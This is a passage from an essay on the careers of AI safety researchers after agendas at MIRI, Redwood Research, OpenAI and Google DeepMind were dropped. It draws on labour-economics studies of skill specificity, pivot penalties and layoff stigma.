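In the weeks around the split, supporters worked on fiscal sponsorship and plans for a new organization. The team had not agreed on a leader or an agenda for it. Some thought the team shouldn't try to agree, because researchers in such an unsettled subject do better when they follow their own ideas. They favoured an umbrella organization that would host individuals and let closer collaboration develop on its own. Similar freedom had suited the theorists at MIRI, but it probably made a successor harder to form, since donors find it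 easier to support a group with a leader and a plan.

The attempt produced AFFINE, the Agent Foundations Field Network, which applied for money on behalf of several former MIRI researchers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists it among the organizations recommended for grants from the donor Jaan Tallinn. The fund warns that some recommendations may never become grants. AFFINE received only fairly small amounts, and the people behind it came to expect the researchers to mostly apply for funding separately. A supporter of the research complained that the work still had no institution to host it.

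By 2026 AFFINE had become mainly a way to bring new people into the subject. *AFFINE a retrospective* describes its first seminar, an intensive retreat for thirty participants at a chateau in Bohemia. Most had some background in science or mathematics, and they spent much of the retreat teaching each other at whiteboards. Demski and Kosoy were among the mentors. The organizers argue that funders and training programmes push newcomers away from basic questions about minds and agency by rewarding work that produces quick, easily judged results. If they are right, the same pressure helps explain why the researchers who left MIRI found it hard to raise money for a joint institution.

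AFFINE has since asked donors to fund its core team and the preparation of a second seminar, scheduled for January. It also wants to start a longer fellowship and eventually a hub that would create and support several research organizations. That hub would be much closer to what the departing team needed in 2024. For now, a mentor can teach at a seminar and meet promising students there, but will still need a salary from somewhere else.

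Research on the agenda continued after the team disbanded. According to Iliad's *Announcing*, a call for applications to Agent Foundations 2026, the third conference in its series, the organizers expected about 35 people for five days at Carnegie Mellon University in March. A subject can evidently keep a small community and regular events for some time after its best-known employer drops it, but 35 people, some of them students or academics with other jobs, are a small labour market.

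Demski found a way to continue. In *Understanding Trust project update*, he reports what he did with his funding in 2025, after a reminder from Manifund, a platform through which donors support individual projects. That spring he supervised four people through AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme. Two of them became coauthors of *Understanding Trust*, a paper he had drafted in 2024, and the group kept meeting weekly after the programme ended. He recorded most of the meetings, hoping to publish videos explaining the agenda, but admits he has been bad at that part of the job, which an employer might have had someone else do.

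In 2026 he was still working on agent foundations. The organizers of the AFFINE seminar quote him as saying that Claude 4.8 had passed a tipping point for him and that he could "just keep going and keep making progress" with it. That may be especially valuable to someone who no longer has a team. He has kept his place in the field with project funding instead of a permanent job, but he was already well known when he left, and readers who said they had learned from his earlier work were willing to pay him directly. A junior colleague with fewer publications could not have relied on that.

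### Redwood Research

Redwood's first large project, begun in mid-2021, used adversarial training, in which researchers look for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train the model on them. Within about half a year, Redwood had also bet seriously on mechanistic interpretability. Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt look back on both projects in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, recorded in 2025 and released in 2026. Shlegeris had led Redwood from the start, and Greenblatt, a researcher, joined soon afterwards and gained more say in how it was run. Their account is unusually frank, but both of them stayed at Redwood.

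Redwood started with six or seven staff and planned to double its technical staff every six months. At that rate, six people would have become 96 in two years. Redwood managed the first doubling by January 2022 and came close to a second by the middle of that year, when it had about 20 people, many of them interns or part-time. Shlegeris says funding seemed plentiful, talented people were entering the field, and FTX was near its peak. He now calls the plan foolish, though he doesn't think the reasons for it were crazy.

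The adversarial training project did not go especially well, and everyone who worked on it eventually left. The doubts about interpretability came from Redwood's own research. Its staff developed a way to measure how well an explanation accounts for a network's behaviour, tried it on explanations researchers had offered over the years, and got unimpressive scores. Meanwhile, Greenblatt had tried to work out how very small language models choose between "is" and "was". He found a mass of overlapping rules that nobody could summarize simply.

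Around December 2022, Redwood was running a bootcamp to train people in interpretability. During a week's break, Shlegeris questioned whether the agenda was worth so much effort and became increasingly sceptical. Both men now think Redwood probably should not have worked on interpretability at all. The participants had come to learn a method that the organization's leader was beginning to doubt, and they could not have known this when they signed up.

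Staff left Redwood for different reasons. Temporary workers reached the end of their terms, some people who were excited about interpretability wanted to continue it elsewhere, and Shlegeris wanted others to leave. He describes telling people that they could try to make it work if they really wanted to stay, but that it would probably be difficult and he was not very optimistic. Greenblatt compared this to a performance improvement plan, the formal process some companies use before dismissing someone. A departure after that conversation could reasonably be called either a resignation or a dismissal, so a count of layoffs at Redwood would leave out much of what happened.

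In 2023 some of the remaining staff joined a new project, which turned out to have too many people and ideas that weren't clear enough. Productivity was disappointing. According to Greenblatt, this made people less excited about working at Redwood and made its leaders less excited about employing them. By then, the leaders had also decided that the organization was too large and not focused enough. Staff numbers therefore fell both because two agendas ended and because the leaders wanted a smaller group.

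Redwood had four full-time staff when it wrote its first paper on AI control, the agenda that replaced interpretability. That was down from about a dozen in January 2022, before most of the interns arrived. One of the four later worked mostly on other things and another joined Anthropic, which left Shlegeris and Greenblatt.

Redwood nearly closed even after its leaders found an agenda they believed in. They thought AI companies might be the best place to carry out the new work, so they planned to publish the paper, attract attention to it, dissolve Redwood and take jobs at those companies. Staff sometimes asked how secure their positions were, and Greenblatt recalls the answer as "Not at all. Who knows?"

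This answer was honest, and it gave people a chance to look for other work while they still had a salary. MIRI was less candid with its researchers in the strategy update it published in early 2024, though it may have told them more in private. Redwood's leaders were considering closure because they expected to do the same research inside a company, but a less experienced employee had no guarantee that a company would hire them too. Considering a wind-down also made Redwood less interested in hiring and candidates less interested in joining, which made it harder to keep the organization going.

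Shlegeris and Greenblatt eventually decided against dissolving Redwood. By the time they recorded the podcast, it had 12 full-time employees and a larger group of interns and fellows, and planned to grow further. They don't mention anyone from the earlier agendas coming back. Shlegeris suggested as a general lesson that an organization should work out what it wants to do, and what its leaders are good at, before hiring a lot of people. Redwood's experience supports this, but an organization that is still finding out what works will probably have to hire at least a few people first.

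### Teams inside OpenAI and Google DeepMind

A large company can move people to other teams when an agenda ends. OpenAI did this for all seven members of its Mission Alignment team in 2026. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers stayed on their team, which changed its goals in 2025. Both groups kept their employer, along with the salary and computing resources that Demski had to replace. They may not all have liked the new work, however. A researcher may accept a transfer and leave six months later, and few people would connect the departure with the decision to drop the agenda.

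The end of OpenAI's Superalignment team in 2024, less than a year after its launch, was more disruptive. MIRI's newsletter summarized an investigation by Kelsey Piper of Vox, who reported that agreements indefinitely barred departing OpenAI employees from criticizing the company or even admitting that the agreements existed. Piper also reported that they could lose equity they had already earned if they broke the rules. OpenAI executives later told former employees that they would not enforce this.

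Until then, someone who left Superalignment could have risked a lot of money by publicly explaining why the work had stalled. This may be partly why Fortune's account of the missing compute came from anonymous sources. It also makes silence hard for outsiders to interpret, because a former employee who says nothing about a wind-down may have no complaint or may have signed an agreement not to speak.

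### The people who are missing from these accounts

The table lists the outcomes supported by the public record. Its last column often describes the organization rather than its staff, because much less is known about where individuals went.

| Case | Why the work ended | What happened to staff | Latest known situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's 2017 programme, 2020 | Leaders lost hope and thought progress was too slow | Some left, some tried a rescue, some changed projects | MIRI works mainly on communications and policy |
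| MIRI's Agent Foundations team, 2024 | Its sponsors doubted it would produce results in time | The team left to work independently | Demski was still working on the agenda in 2026 |
| Redwood's first two agendas, 2022–23 | Disappointing results | Most left, some under pressure | Redwood had 12 full-time staff in 2025 |
| OpenAI's Superalignment team, 2024 | Its leaders left amid a dispute over priorities | OpenAI dissolved the team | OpenAI put safety and research under one vice-president in 2026 |
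| OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, 2026 | OpenAI disbanded it | All seven moved to other teams | Still at OpenAI at the time of the move |
| Google DeepMind's interpretability team, 2025 | The team chose more practical goals | They kept their positions | The team kept its name and lead |

People who left the field are the hardest to trace. Redwood went from about 20 people to two, but Shlegeris and Greenblatt name a new employer for only one of those who left when they discuss the history of its size. Many of the others, but not all, were interns who had never planned to stay. Demski is easy to follow because he stayed in the same subject, wrote about losing his job and asked readers for money. A colleague who took an ordinary programming job that summer would have had little reason to write about it.

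As with the surveys of fellowship alumni, the known outcomes are probably better than the typical one, at least for people who wanted to stay in AI safety. Some of those who left the field may be earning more and enjoying their work. To learn the typical outcome, someone would need to start with old staff lists, such as the recruits MIRI introduced by name in December 2019, and look up each person, including those who no longer work in AI safety.

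## How much of a researcher's skill survives a change of agenda?

The programmers who left MIRI after 2020 could program as well as before, but few other AI safety groups wanted their skills in Haskell and type theory. Economists have traditionally attributed this kind of loss to skills that are useful at only one firm, such as knowing whom to ask to get something done. In *Firm-Specific Human Capital*, Lazear (2009) proposed instead that almost all skills are general and that employers differ in the mix they want.

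Lazear doubted the older explanation because, in many studies of earnings, an extra year with the same employer raises pay nearly as much as an extra year of work in general, and it is hard to believe that people learn that much about one firm's habits. A 2003 version of his paper gives the example of a small Silicon Valley company that makes tax software. Its managers need to know some tax law, some economics and some Java programming. Many firms want each of these skills, but hardly any want all three in the same quantities, so a manager who leaves will probably take a job that uses two of them and wastes the third.

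### One researcher, two employers

In the model, a worker has an amount A of one skill and B of another. An employer values the worker at λA + (1 − λ)B, where λ is the weight the employer gives the first skill. Suppose an organization with a theoretical agenda gives specialist theory a weight of 0.8 and machine learning engineering 0.2, while the outside market gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The table compares two invented researchers.

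| Researcher | Theory | Engineering | Value to the agenda employer | Value outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 8 | 2 | 6.8 | 2.6 |
| Mixed | 5 | 6 | 5.2 | 5.9 |

If the agenda ends, the specialist loses 4.2, or 62% of her value, even though her skills haven't changed. The mixed researcher gains 0.7. The loss equals the difference between the two employers' weights multiplied by the difference between the researcher's two skills, or 0.7 × 6 for the specialist. It is therefore large only if the employers weight the skills differently and the researcher is much better at one than the other. In exchange for this protection, the mixed researcher is worth about a quarter less to the employer than the specialist while the agenda lasts.

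People develop more lopsided skills when they expect to stay in a job longer. In Lazear's model, workers choose their skills before they know whether they will keep their job. They weight each skill by an average of its value to their current employer and its value in the outside market, and the employer's share of that average rises with their chance of staying. If the cost of acquiring a skill rises with its square, a researcher with a 90% chance of staying would choose 7.3 units of theory and 2.7 of engineering, and losing her job would cut her value by half, from 6.4 to 3.2. With a 60% chance of staying, she would choose 5.2 and 4.8, and losing her job would cut her value by about 5%.

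Researchers who feel secure in their jobs have less reason to broaden their skills, so they lose the most if those jobs end. Leaders who are honest about the chance of closure, as Redwood's were in 2023, give staff a reason to broaden their skills while they still have a salary. MIRI's plan at the start of 2024 to expand its research team would have given anyone who believed it less reason to do so.

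The loss also grows with time. Someone who survives the first round of cuts has more reason to learn what the employer wants, so each round of training is more specific to the current job than the last. A researcher in her fifth year on an agenda can therefore have more to lose than a new recruit, even if both are equally likely to lose their jobs.

In Lazear's 2003 simulations, workers who left their employer earned less than those who stayed, and the gap was larger when employers differed more in the skills they wanted. Workers had a 90% chance of staying. When the relative weights employers put on two skills were spread evenly between 0 and 1, those who left earned about 23% less on average. When each employer wanted only one of the two skills, the gap was about 47%. The second case is closer to agent foundations, where the few employers want theory and nearly everyone else wants something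 different.

A thicker market, meaning one with more job offers, reduces the loss. If our specialist finds a second employer who gives the two skills equal weight, she is worth 5.0 there and loses 1.8 instead of 4.2. Lazear finds that workers in thick markets also specialize more, because they can expect to find a similar job if they have to leave. On this reasoning, deep expertise in interpretability is a safer investment than equally deep expertise in agent foundations, though it would become less safe if several interpretability employers dropped the subject at once.

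The employer may also have to pay for some of the learning, because people are reluctant to spend their own time and money on an unusual combination of skills that only one organization will fully reward. Lazear uses this reluctance to explain why firms pay for training that looks useful everywhere.

In *Human capital specificity*, Poletaev and Robinson used American surveys of people who lost their jobs between 1984 and 2000, and described each job by how much it required of four basic skills. Wage losses followed changes in this skill mix more closely than changes of industry or occupation, and the large losses came from moves to jobs that demanded much less skill. For an alignment researcher, this suggests that the title of her next job matters less than the work she would do in it. A theorist who stays in AI safety but spends her time organizing events may lose more than an interpretability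 researcher who leaves for an ordinary machine learning job.

The model adds the two skills together, but in research they may multiply. A theorist who can also run experiments might test an idea that neither a pure theorist nor a pure engineer would have tried. The mixed researcher would then be worth more than the table suggests, including to the agenda employer. The model also treats skills as fixed once someone leaves, although people keep learning. Lazear himself expects the loss to be largest just after a job ends and to shrink over time, and he cites evidence that it does.

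### What carries over from three kinds of alignment work

Nobody has measured how much employers value each of an alignment researcher's skills, so the next table is a judgement based on the day-to-day work. It covers agent foundations, interpretability and evaluations (tests of what an AI system can do or is inclined to do).

| Work | What carries over | What mostly doesn't | Closest other jobs |
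|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Writing proofs, defining vague ideas precisely, finding hidden assumptions | Formal systems that only a small community uses, and a sense of which of its open problems matter | Academic mathematics, philosophy and theoretical computer science; formal verification of software; teaching |
| Interpretability | Programming, designing experiments, running and modifying neural networks | Detailed knowledge of one method of taking networks apart, and the software built around it | Machine learning research and engineering; monitoring AI systems; evaluations |
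| Evaluations | Designing tests, statistics, building software that runs AI agents, explaining results to non-specialists | Knowledge of particular benchmarks, older models and in-house scoring tools | Testing at AI companies; government institutes; auditing; security work |

An agent foundations researcher has very general abilities, but the jobs that use them are either scarce or far from AI safety. Working on infra-Bayesianism, for example, takes skill in probability theory and analysis that a mathematics department would recognize, but the theory has only a few users. Someone who has spent four years on it could teach probability next term, but would probably need much longer to get a permanent research post, since departments hire people to work on problems their existing faculty care about. Machine learning jobs in industry would use even less of what she knows. She would be hired for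 her general ability and start well below an engineer of the same age.

Interpretability is easier to leave, because the expertise rests on skills that other employers want. To find out whether part of a network represents deception, a researcher has to assemble examples, record the network's activity, fit a simple classifier and check that it hasn't just learned to recognize certain words. Someone building a monitor to catch misuse of a commercial model follows almost the same steps. A researcher who moves to that job would have little use for her detailed knowledge of, say, how to tune one kind of decomposition so that it gives clean results. Inside a large laboratory she could experiment on the newest models, but elsewhere she may have to use models whose internals are public, however skilled she is.

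An evaluator's knowledge goes out of date even if the agenda continues. A test that was hard for models one year can be too easy the next, and the tricks for getting the best performance from a particular model stop being useful when that model is retired. Evaluators are therefore used to replacing what they know. Many companies, including ones that don't care about safety, also need people who can tell whether an AI system works, so an evaluator's skills are probably the most marketable of the three.

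Some moves between these fields are harder than others. An interpretability researcher who joins an evaluations team still writes Python, runs models and worries about misleading results. A theorist who joins an interpretability or evaluations team has to learn most of the daily work from scratch. An evaluator would find it equally hard to move into agent foundations, which is one reason an opening there is of little use to people leaving an empirical agenda.

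Experience can also get in the way. *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier* (Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili, 2019) describes a 1942 experiment in which the psychologist Abraham Luchins gave people five water-jug puzzles that all had the same laborious solution, then puzzles that they could solve in the same way or by a much simpler method. Nobody who had done the full set found the simpler method, but over 60% of a control group that Luchins had warned to be careful did. A researcher who has spent years on elaborate techniques might similarly use one where a simple method would do, as happened with steering models. But the warning helped a lot in the experiment, so this kind of loss may be easy to reverse once somebody points it out.

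Teodoridis and colleagues discuss other research suggesting that experts take with them an ability to recognise the principle behind a problem. Physicists group physics problems by underlying principle, while beginners group them by whatever the question mentions. An interpretability expert who sees that a new monitoring problem is about predicting behaviour on unfamiliar data has an advantage over a beginner, even if she can't use any of her old software on it.

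### The pivot penalty

*The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best large-scale evidence on changing topics. It uses 37 million papers and 1.8 million patents to measure how far researchers moved from their recent work and how much impact the new work had.

Hill and colleagues measured a move by counting how often each new paper cited each journal, and doing the same for the papers its author had published in the previous three years. Pivot size is one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists, where cosine similarity is a standard measure of how closely two sets of proportions match. A paper that cites the same journals in the same proportions as before has a pivot size of 0, and a paper that cites none of them has a pivot size of 1. If a researcher used to take 80% of her references from logic journals and 20% from machine learning journals, and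 her new paper takes 10% and 90%, her pivot size is 0.65. Hill and colleagues give the examples of three researchers who wrote about COVID-19 in 2020, with pivot sizes of 0.18, 0.51 and 0.95.

Of the papers that stayed closest to the researcher's earlier work, 7.4% were among the 5% most cited in their field and year. Of the papers that moved furthest from it, only 2.2% were, less than a third of that rate.

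Part of that difference comes from who pivots. People who change topic a lot may have weaker records to begin with, or work in places with less support, so Hill and colleagues also compared papers by the same researcher. The gap was smaller but did not disappear, so at least some of it seems to come from changing topic itself.

The penalty appears in nearly every field and has grown over the past five decades. It affects researchers at every career stage, whether or not they are productive, and collaborators and funding do not remove it. Papers that involve large pivots are also less likely to be published, so the result is harder to dismiss as a quirk of citation habits, although editors and readers may share those habits.

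The penalty also appears in patents, even though company inventors have less control over their topics than academics do. Many of the inventors' pivots were very small or very large, and Hill and colleagues suggest that this is partly because managers tell research groups either to continue in an existing area or to enter a new one. A laboratory moving a safety team onto new work is a fairly similar case, which suggests that the penalty remains even when an employer arranges the move.

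### Researchers who had to move

Researchers usually choose when to change topics, so a low-impact pivot might only mean that their old project was already failing. Hill and colleagues therefore studied retractions, which suddenly give researchers who have been building on the retracted paper a reason to leave that line of work. They compared 164,988 such researchers, before and after the retraction, with similar researchers who had not relied on the paper.

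Researchers who had relied on a retracted paper moved further from their earlier work, and their hit rate fell by 0.4 percentage points relative to the comparison group. It fell by 0.7 points among those who had relied on the paper more heavily. The average hit rate is about 5%, so these are losses of roughly 8% and 14%. Both are far smaller than the difference in hit rate between the smallest and largest pivots, presumably because most of these researchers had to abandon only part of their work.

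COVID-19 drew researchers to a new subject without forcing them out of their old one. Hill and colleagues searched titles and abstracts and found about 95,500 papers on it from 2020. High demand for this research partly offset the penalty for changing subject, but authors whose earlier work was further from COVID-19 still tended to have less impact. A researcher leaving a dropped agenda may therefore lose less by moving to a subject in urgent demand, even if her background isn't ideal.

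### Does the penalty apply to alignment researchers?

Citations measure attention from other authors, so they are a poor measure of skill and an even poorer measure of whether work made AI safer. A report that persuades one company to change how it tests a model may get very few citations. An evaluator of an earlier version of the paper for The Unjournal (2025), which publishes reviews of research, also raised the timing of rewards. Other people in a field may take several years to notice a newcomer, in which case a low early count would exaggerate the loss. The evaluator thought the paper had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough, and noted that changes in what journals want to publish could explain some of the result. Readers may also cite newcomers less because they don't know them.

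The evaluator also questioned the use of journals instead of fields, but the penalty remained when Hill and colleagues replaced their 40,225 journals with 154 fields. Most pivots looked much smaller with fields, and only 5% of papers scored above 0.5.

Hill and colleagues measure the size of a researcher's pivot by the venues she cites, which works less well for alignment research. The database they used treats a series of preprints, which are papers posted before formal publication, as a single venue. An agent foundations researcher and an interpretability researcher might both take most of their references from the same preprint server, so someone who moved from one field to the other would hardly register as having pivoted, even if she took two years to learn the new work. The database also covers journals, conference proceedings and books, but much of the discussion in alignment happens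 in forum posts. Readers therefore can't use the study's pivot sizes to estimate how large a given change of agenda would be.

The study was also limited to researchers with at least five papers, each with at least five references. Many junior staff at AI safety nonprofits have not published that many. Someone who gave up research after losing an agenda would have no later papers, so the data show the penalty only for people who kept publishing.

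A retraction discredits something the researcher relied on, while the results of an agenda that is wound down may still be true. But a researcher whose source is retracted normally keeps her salary, colleagues and equipment, so the retraction figures don't reflect the kind of interruption that Demski had when he left MIRI.

The retraction results are probably the better guide for someone who keeps her job and moves to a neighbouring agenda, and they suggest a modest loss. The DeepMind interpretability team's change of direction in 2025 was a move of this kind. A theorist who has to start again in empirical machine learning is closer to the largest pivots and could lose much more. Even then, the full gap between 7.4% and 2.2% would overstate the effect of moving, because it includes differences between people who move and people who stay.

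### When is it better to specialize?

If a researcher loses a lot by changing agendas, she could protect herself by working on several topics from the start. Teodoridis and colleagues show that the sacrifice this requires depends on how fast the field is changing. They studied theoretical mathematicians before and after the collapse of the Soviet Union, when a large body of previously hidden work suddenly became available to the rest of the world.

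Soviet mathematicians had been much further ahead in some subfields than in others. The collapse of the Soviet Union therefore sped up some parts of mathematics and left others nearly unchanged, for reasons unrelated to what Western mathematicians were doing. The statistician Persi Diaconis told the *New York Times* in 1990 that he had been stuck on a problem for 20 years. Nobody he asked in America could help, but a Soviet colleague told him that mathematicians there had done a lot of work on such problems.

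The study followed 6,358 mathematicians outside the Soviet Union from 1980 to 2000, all of whom had published at least four papers before its collapse. Teodoridis and colleagues classed mathematicians as specialists if all of those papers fell in just one of 33 subfields, and as generalists if they were in the most diversified tenth. They simultaneously compared specialists with generalists, the years before 1990 with the years after, and the subfields most affected by Soviet work with the rest.

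In the slower subfields, specialists' output, counting both papers and the citations to them, dropped by about 22% relative to that of generalists. In the faster subfields, the change in specialists' relative output was about 83% better than in the slower ones, which put them roughly 43% ahead of generalists, compared with where each group had started. Generalists in fast subfields also did about 37% worse than generalists in slow ones.

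Specialists do better in fast-moving fields because new results are most useful to people who know a subject well enough to see what they make possible. In a slow field, specialists gradually use up the good combinations of familiar ideas, so someone who can borrow from elsewhere has an advantage. Collaborators seem to have noticed the difference, as specialists' number of collaborators in the fast subfields rose by as much as 46% relative to that of generalists, with the slower subfields as the baseline.

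A mathematician who split his papers equally between two of the study's 33 subfields scored just high enough to count as a generalist. The equivalent in AI safety might be someone who divides her time between interpretability and evaluations. Both researchers would look narrow to an outsider. The study provides little evidence about people who combine, say, machine learning with law.

George Borjas and Kirk Doran's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* examined the arrival of Soviet mathematicians in the United States after 1992. American mathematicians whose research overlapped with theirs became less productive and were less likely to write an outstanding paper. More of them moved to lower-quality institutions or stopped publishing actively. Borjas and Doran's *Cognitive Mobility* also found that Americans moved away from the subfields that received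 many émigrés.

The two sets of results are compatible, because new ideas can help specialists while new competitors hurt them. Teodoridis and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by looking only at mathematicians in Japan, which had no documented immigration of Soviet mathematicians, and their results held. Specialists therefore do best when new ideas enter a field faster than new competitors. In interpretability, both arrived together, so early specialists may not have gained as much as the mathematicians in Japan.

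In alignment research, agent foundations produces far fewer papers and posts than interpretability. If that means it is also changing more slowly, a theorist should lose little by working on a second topic, and her work may even improve. She also has fewer employers to go to. An interpretability researcher would lose more by dividing her time, but can more easily find another employer who wants her speciality. Output is only a rough measure of how fast a field is changing, though, because one important theorem can change a small field more than fifty routine papers.

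Teodoridis and colleagues make an exception for upheavals that overturn a field's foundations, as Einstein's work did in physics. Specialists may then have no advantage over generalists, because their ways of solving problems depended on assumptions that no longer hold. This applies to specialists whose agenda ended because its central idea failed. Those whose agenda only ran out of money could regain their lead if someone funded the work again.

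### When AI systems write most of the code

Engineering was the safe skill in the invented example because its weight in the outside market was 0.9. By 2026, AI systems were writing most of the code at some laboratories. This could help or hurt our specialist, depending on how the price of engineering changes.

Suppose an AI system gives everyone at least 5 units of engineering. The specialist now has 8 units of theory and 5 of engineering, and is worth 5.3 outside instead of 2.6. Her value now falls by 2.1 if she loses her job, half as much as before. The mixed researcher already had 6 units of engineering and is still worth 5.9 outside, so the gap between their outside values has shrunk from 3.3 to 0.6.

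But employers have no reason to pay a person for work they can get free from a machine. If they pay only for engineering skill above the first 5 units, the specialist is worth 0.8 outside and the mixed researcher 1.4. The gap is still small, but both have lost most of their outside value. The mixed researcher gave up some standing inside the organization to learn a skill that would protect him, and it now protects him much less. Actual AI systems are not free and still make mistakes, so what employers really pay should fall between these two cases.

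Routine programming is the skill most likely to stop being scarce, such as turning a paper's method into working code, writing a standard training script, or moving a project from one programming language to another. Leaving behind a specialized language would matter less today than in 2020. A Haskell programmer leaving MIRI could have an AI system write the Python while he learned what the experiments were for, but he would also face more competition because every other applicant could do the same.

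Judgement may stay scarce. Someone still has to decide which experiments are worth running and notice when a good result comes from a mistake. Redwood's interpretability staff practised this when they tested their field's explanations of neural networks, and a new employer could use that experience on almost any empirical project.

Yet AI systems are making progress on judgement as well. *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5 Pro's ratings of working papers in economics and social science with those of paid experts. On several criteria, the model's ratings agreed with the experts' nearly as well as the experts' ratings agreed with each other. But its ratings fell within a narrow range, which is a serious weakness for picking out the one excellent project among decent ones, and that is much of what a senior researcher does. Newer models may do better,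 and agreement among reviewers is a low standard because reviewers often disagree.

Specialists may also need the right tools for their knowledge to help. *Domain Experts are Essential for Creativity in the Algorithmic Age* (Lazar, Lifshitz et al., 2025) found that experts produced 11% more creative solutions when they used search tools designed to surface varied information, but did no better than novices with standard search tools. An organization that hires a specialist from another agenda and gives her the same tools as everyone else might see little benefit from her knowledge and wrongly conclude that it does not transfer.

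Whether AI makes retraining easier probably depends on the field a researcher is moving into. FQxI's *Risky Business* reports on a study by James Evans of the University of Chicago and colleagues, published in *Nature* in January 2026, which analysed 41 million papers. Researchers who used AI published more than three times as many papers as those who did not, and advanced faster in their careers. The study also found that AI tools favoured established fields over new ideas. Part of the difference in output may be because ambitious and well-funded researchers were quicker to adopt the tools. If AI helps more in fields with more existing work to learn from, a theorist will find it easier to retrain as a machine learning engineer than an engineer will find it to enter agent foundations.

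Demski, by contrast, found Claude a great help with agent foundations in 2026, but he had worked on the subject for years and could tell when an argument was wrong. A newcomer who asks an AI system to explain infra-Bayesianism might get a fluent answer containing a mistake she can't detect. Until she can check the answer herself, she still needs someone who understands the theory, and after a wind-down those people may be busy looking for work.

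A theorist who moves into empirical research can easily notice some mistakes, because code crashes or a model that should have improved gets worse. An AI assistant can help her produce her first working experiment in days, when it might once have taken months. Learning to judge whether a result is believable will take her longer, since a misleading experiment can run without errors. She still learns this mostly by running such experiments and having an experienced colleague find the mistakes.

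## Does work on an abandoned agenda damage a researcher's reputation?

A researcher whose skills are still useful after her organization drops its agenda has to convince people who have never worked with her. A hiring manager who sees, say, three years at that organization on her application might draw conclusions about her ability, her judgement in choosing the agenda, or her fit with the new job. The manager could decide she is an excellent mathematician who made a reasonable bet, and still not want her on an evaluations team.

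### Closures and layoffs

In *Layoffs and Lemons*, Gibbons and Katz (1991) studied what employers infer about workers' ability when they lose a job. In their model, a firm learns how productive its workers are by employing them, then decides whom to keep. Other firms see only that decision. They offer more to workers the firm wants to keep, which makes it unprofitable to keep the least productive ones. The firm lays those workers off, and other firms offer them less because they infer that laid-off workers are less productive. When a whole plant closes, everyone loses their job regardless of ability, so other firms have no reason to think less of them.

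To test this, Gibbons and Katz used US surveys from January 1984 and 1986 that asked about jobs lost in the previous five years. Their sample was 3,427 men who had since found work, 1,179 of them from white-collar jobs. The model applies best to white-collar workers, because union contracts often require firms to lay off the newest workers first, whatever their ability. Unions covered 38.5% of comparable blue-collar workers but only 10.4% of white-collar workers.

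Among white-collar men with similar backgrounds, those who had been laid off lost 5.5 percentage points more of their pay than those whose plant had closed. The two groups had earned almost the same before losing their jobs, so employers do not seem to have already rated the laid-off men lower. The estimate is fairly imprecise, with a standard error of 2.8 points. There was no clear gap among blue-collar men.

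The gap was larger for white-collar men who had been with their employer for at least two years, whose new pay was 8.2% lower after a layoff than after a closure. Men with shorter tenure showed no clear difference, which makes sense if an employer needs time to learn how good someone is. Laid-off workers also stayed out of work about 25% longer, though Gibbons and Katz attribute only part of that to reputation.

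Hu and Taber's *Layoffs, Lemons, Race, and Gender* repeated the comparison with many more years of data and found the same pattern for white men. But white women, black women and black men lost more after a plant closing than after a layoff. The argument about reputation may still be right for those groups, but other effects were evidently larger.

### How far should an employer change its estimate?

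An invented example shows how much the type of job loss could matter. Suppose a hiring manager believes that 60 of an organization's 100 researchers are good enough for the job she wants to fill. If the organization closes, all 100 are looking for work, and she still estimates a 60% chance that any one of them is good enough.

Now suppose that the organization survives and chooses which researchers to lay off, cutting 12 of the able ones (20%) and 24 of the less able ones (60%). Only 12 of the 36 are able, so her estimate of the chance that a laid-off researcher is able falls to 33%.

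Public work can outweigh this. Suppose 70% of able researchers and 20% of less able ones have a strong public paper. If a full closure puts 100 researchers on the job market and 60 of them are able, then 42 able and 8 less able researchers have such a paper. Having one therefore raises the estimated chance that a researcher is able from 60% to 84%. The table includes a few other cases.

| What the hiring manager knows | Estimated chance that the researcher is able |
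|---|---|
| The whole organization closed | 60% |
| The organization selected her for layoff | 33% |
| The organization made layoffs and kept her | 75% |
| Full closure, and she has a strong public paper | 84% |
| Full closure, and she was free to publish but has no strong paper | 36% |
| Selected for layoff, and she has a strong public paper | 64% |

In this example, a strong paper raises the estimated chance that a researcher is able by more than the layoff lowers it, but that depends on the invented numbers. If 50% of able researchers and 45% of less able ones had a strong paper, having one would be weak evidence of ability, and the estimated chance that a laid-off researcher with a strong paper is able would be only about 36%.

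The end of MIRI's Agent Foundations team in 2024 resembled a plant closing. The whole team left, so a hiring manager had little reason to think less of any one member. The 2020 departures are harder to interpret because some people stayed. MIRI attributed the departures to its move away from work that particularly suited the people who left, which is an explanation based on fit. Gibbons and Katz point out that a poor match with one employer need not be evidence about the next, so leaving for that reason should carry no stigma.

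An outsider has to decide whether to believe this kind of explanation. Suppose the manager in the example thinks it equally likely that the organization chose whom to let go by ability, as before, or let the same number of people go for unrelated reasons. Her estimate for someone who left is then 47%, about halfway between the figures for a full closure and a selective layoff. At Redwood, some people's terms ended and the leaders discouraged others from staying, so even a well-informed outsider might not know which had happened to a particular person.

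### Secrecy and the missing record

Many of MIRI's staff could not rely on a strong published paper like the one in the example. MIRI's *2018 Update* announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", so results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them.

MIRI worried mainly that a better theory of how to align AI might also help people build more powerful AI. It was hard to predict which insights would do so. Its researchers had noticed themselves avoiding ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew nothing would be shared. MIRI also thought its early results would be little use to outsiders, and that explaining them would take time away from research.

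MIRI expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. Attracting and evaluating new researchers would be harder, people elsewhere would give it less feedback, and donors would have less to judge it by. MIRI did not list the effect on staff who might later need another job, but it did tell applicants that working there would be "a pretty terrible deal if all you wanted was a job", which gave them some warning.

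In the invented example, an employer who knows about the secrecy learns nothing from a missing paper, so after a full closure the employer still puts the chance that any given researcher is able at 60%. If everyone could have published, half of the researchers would have a strong paper and be rated at 84%, and the other half would be rated at 36%. The average rating would be about 70% for able researchers and about 46% for less able ones. Secrecy therefore lowers the average rating of able researchers by about 10 points and raises that of less able ones by about 14.

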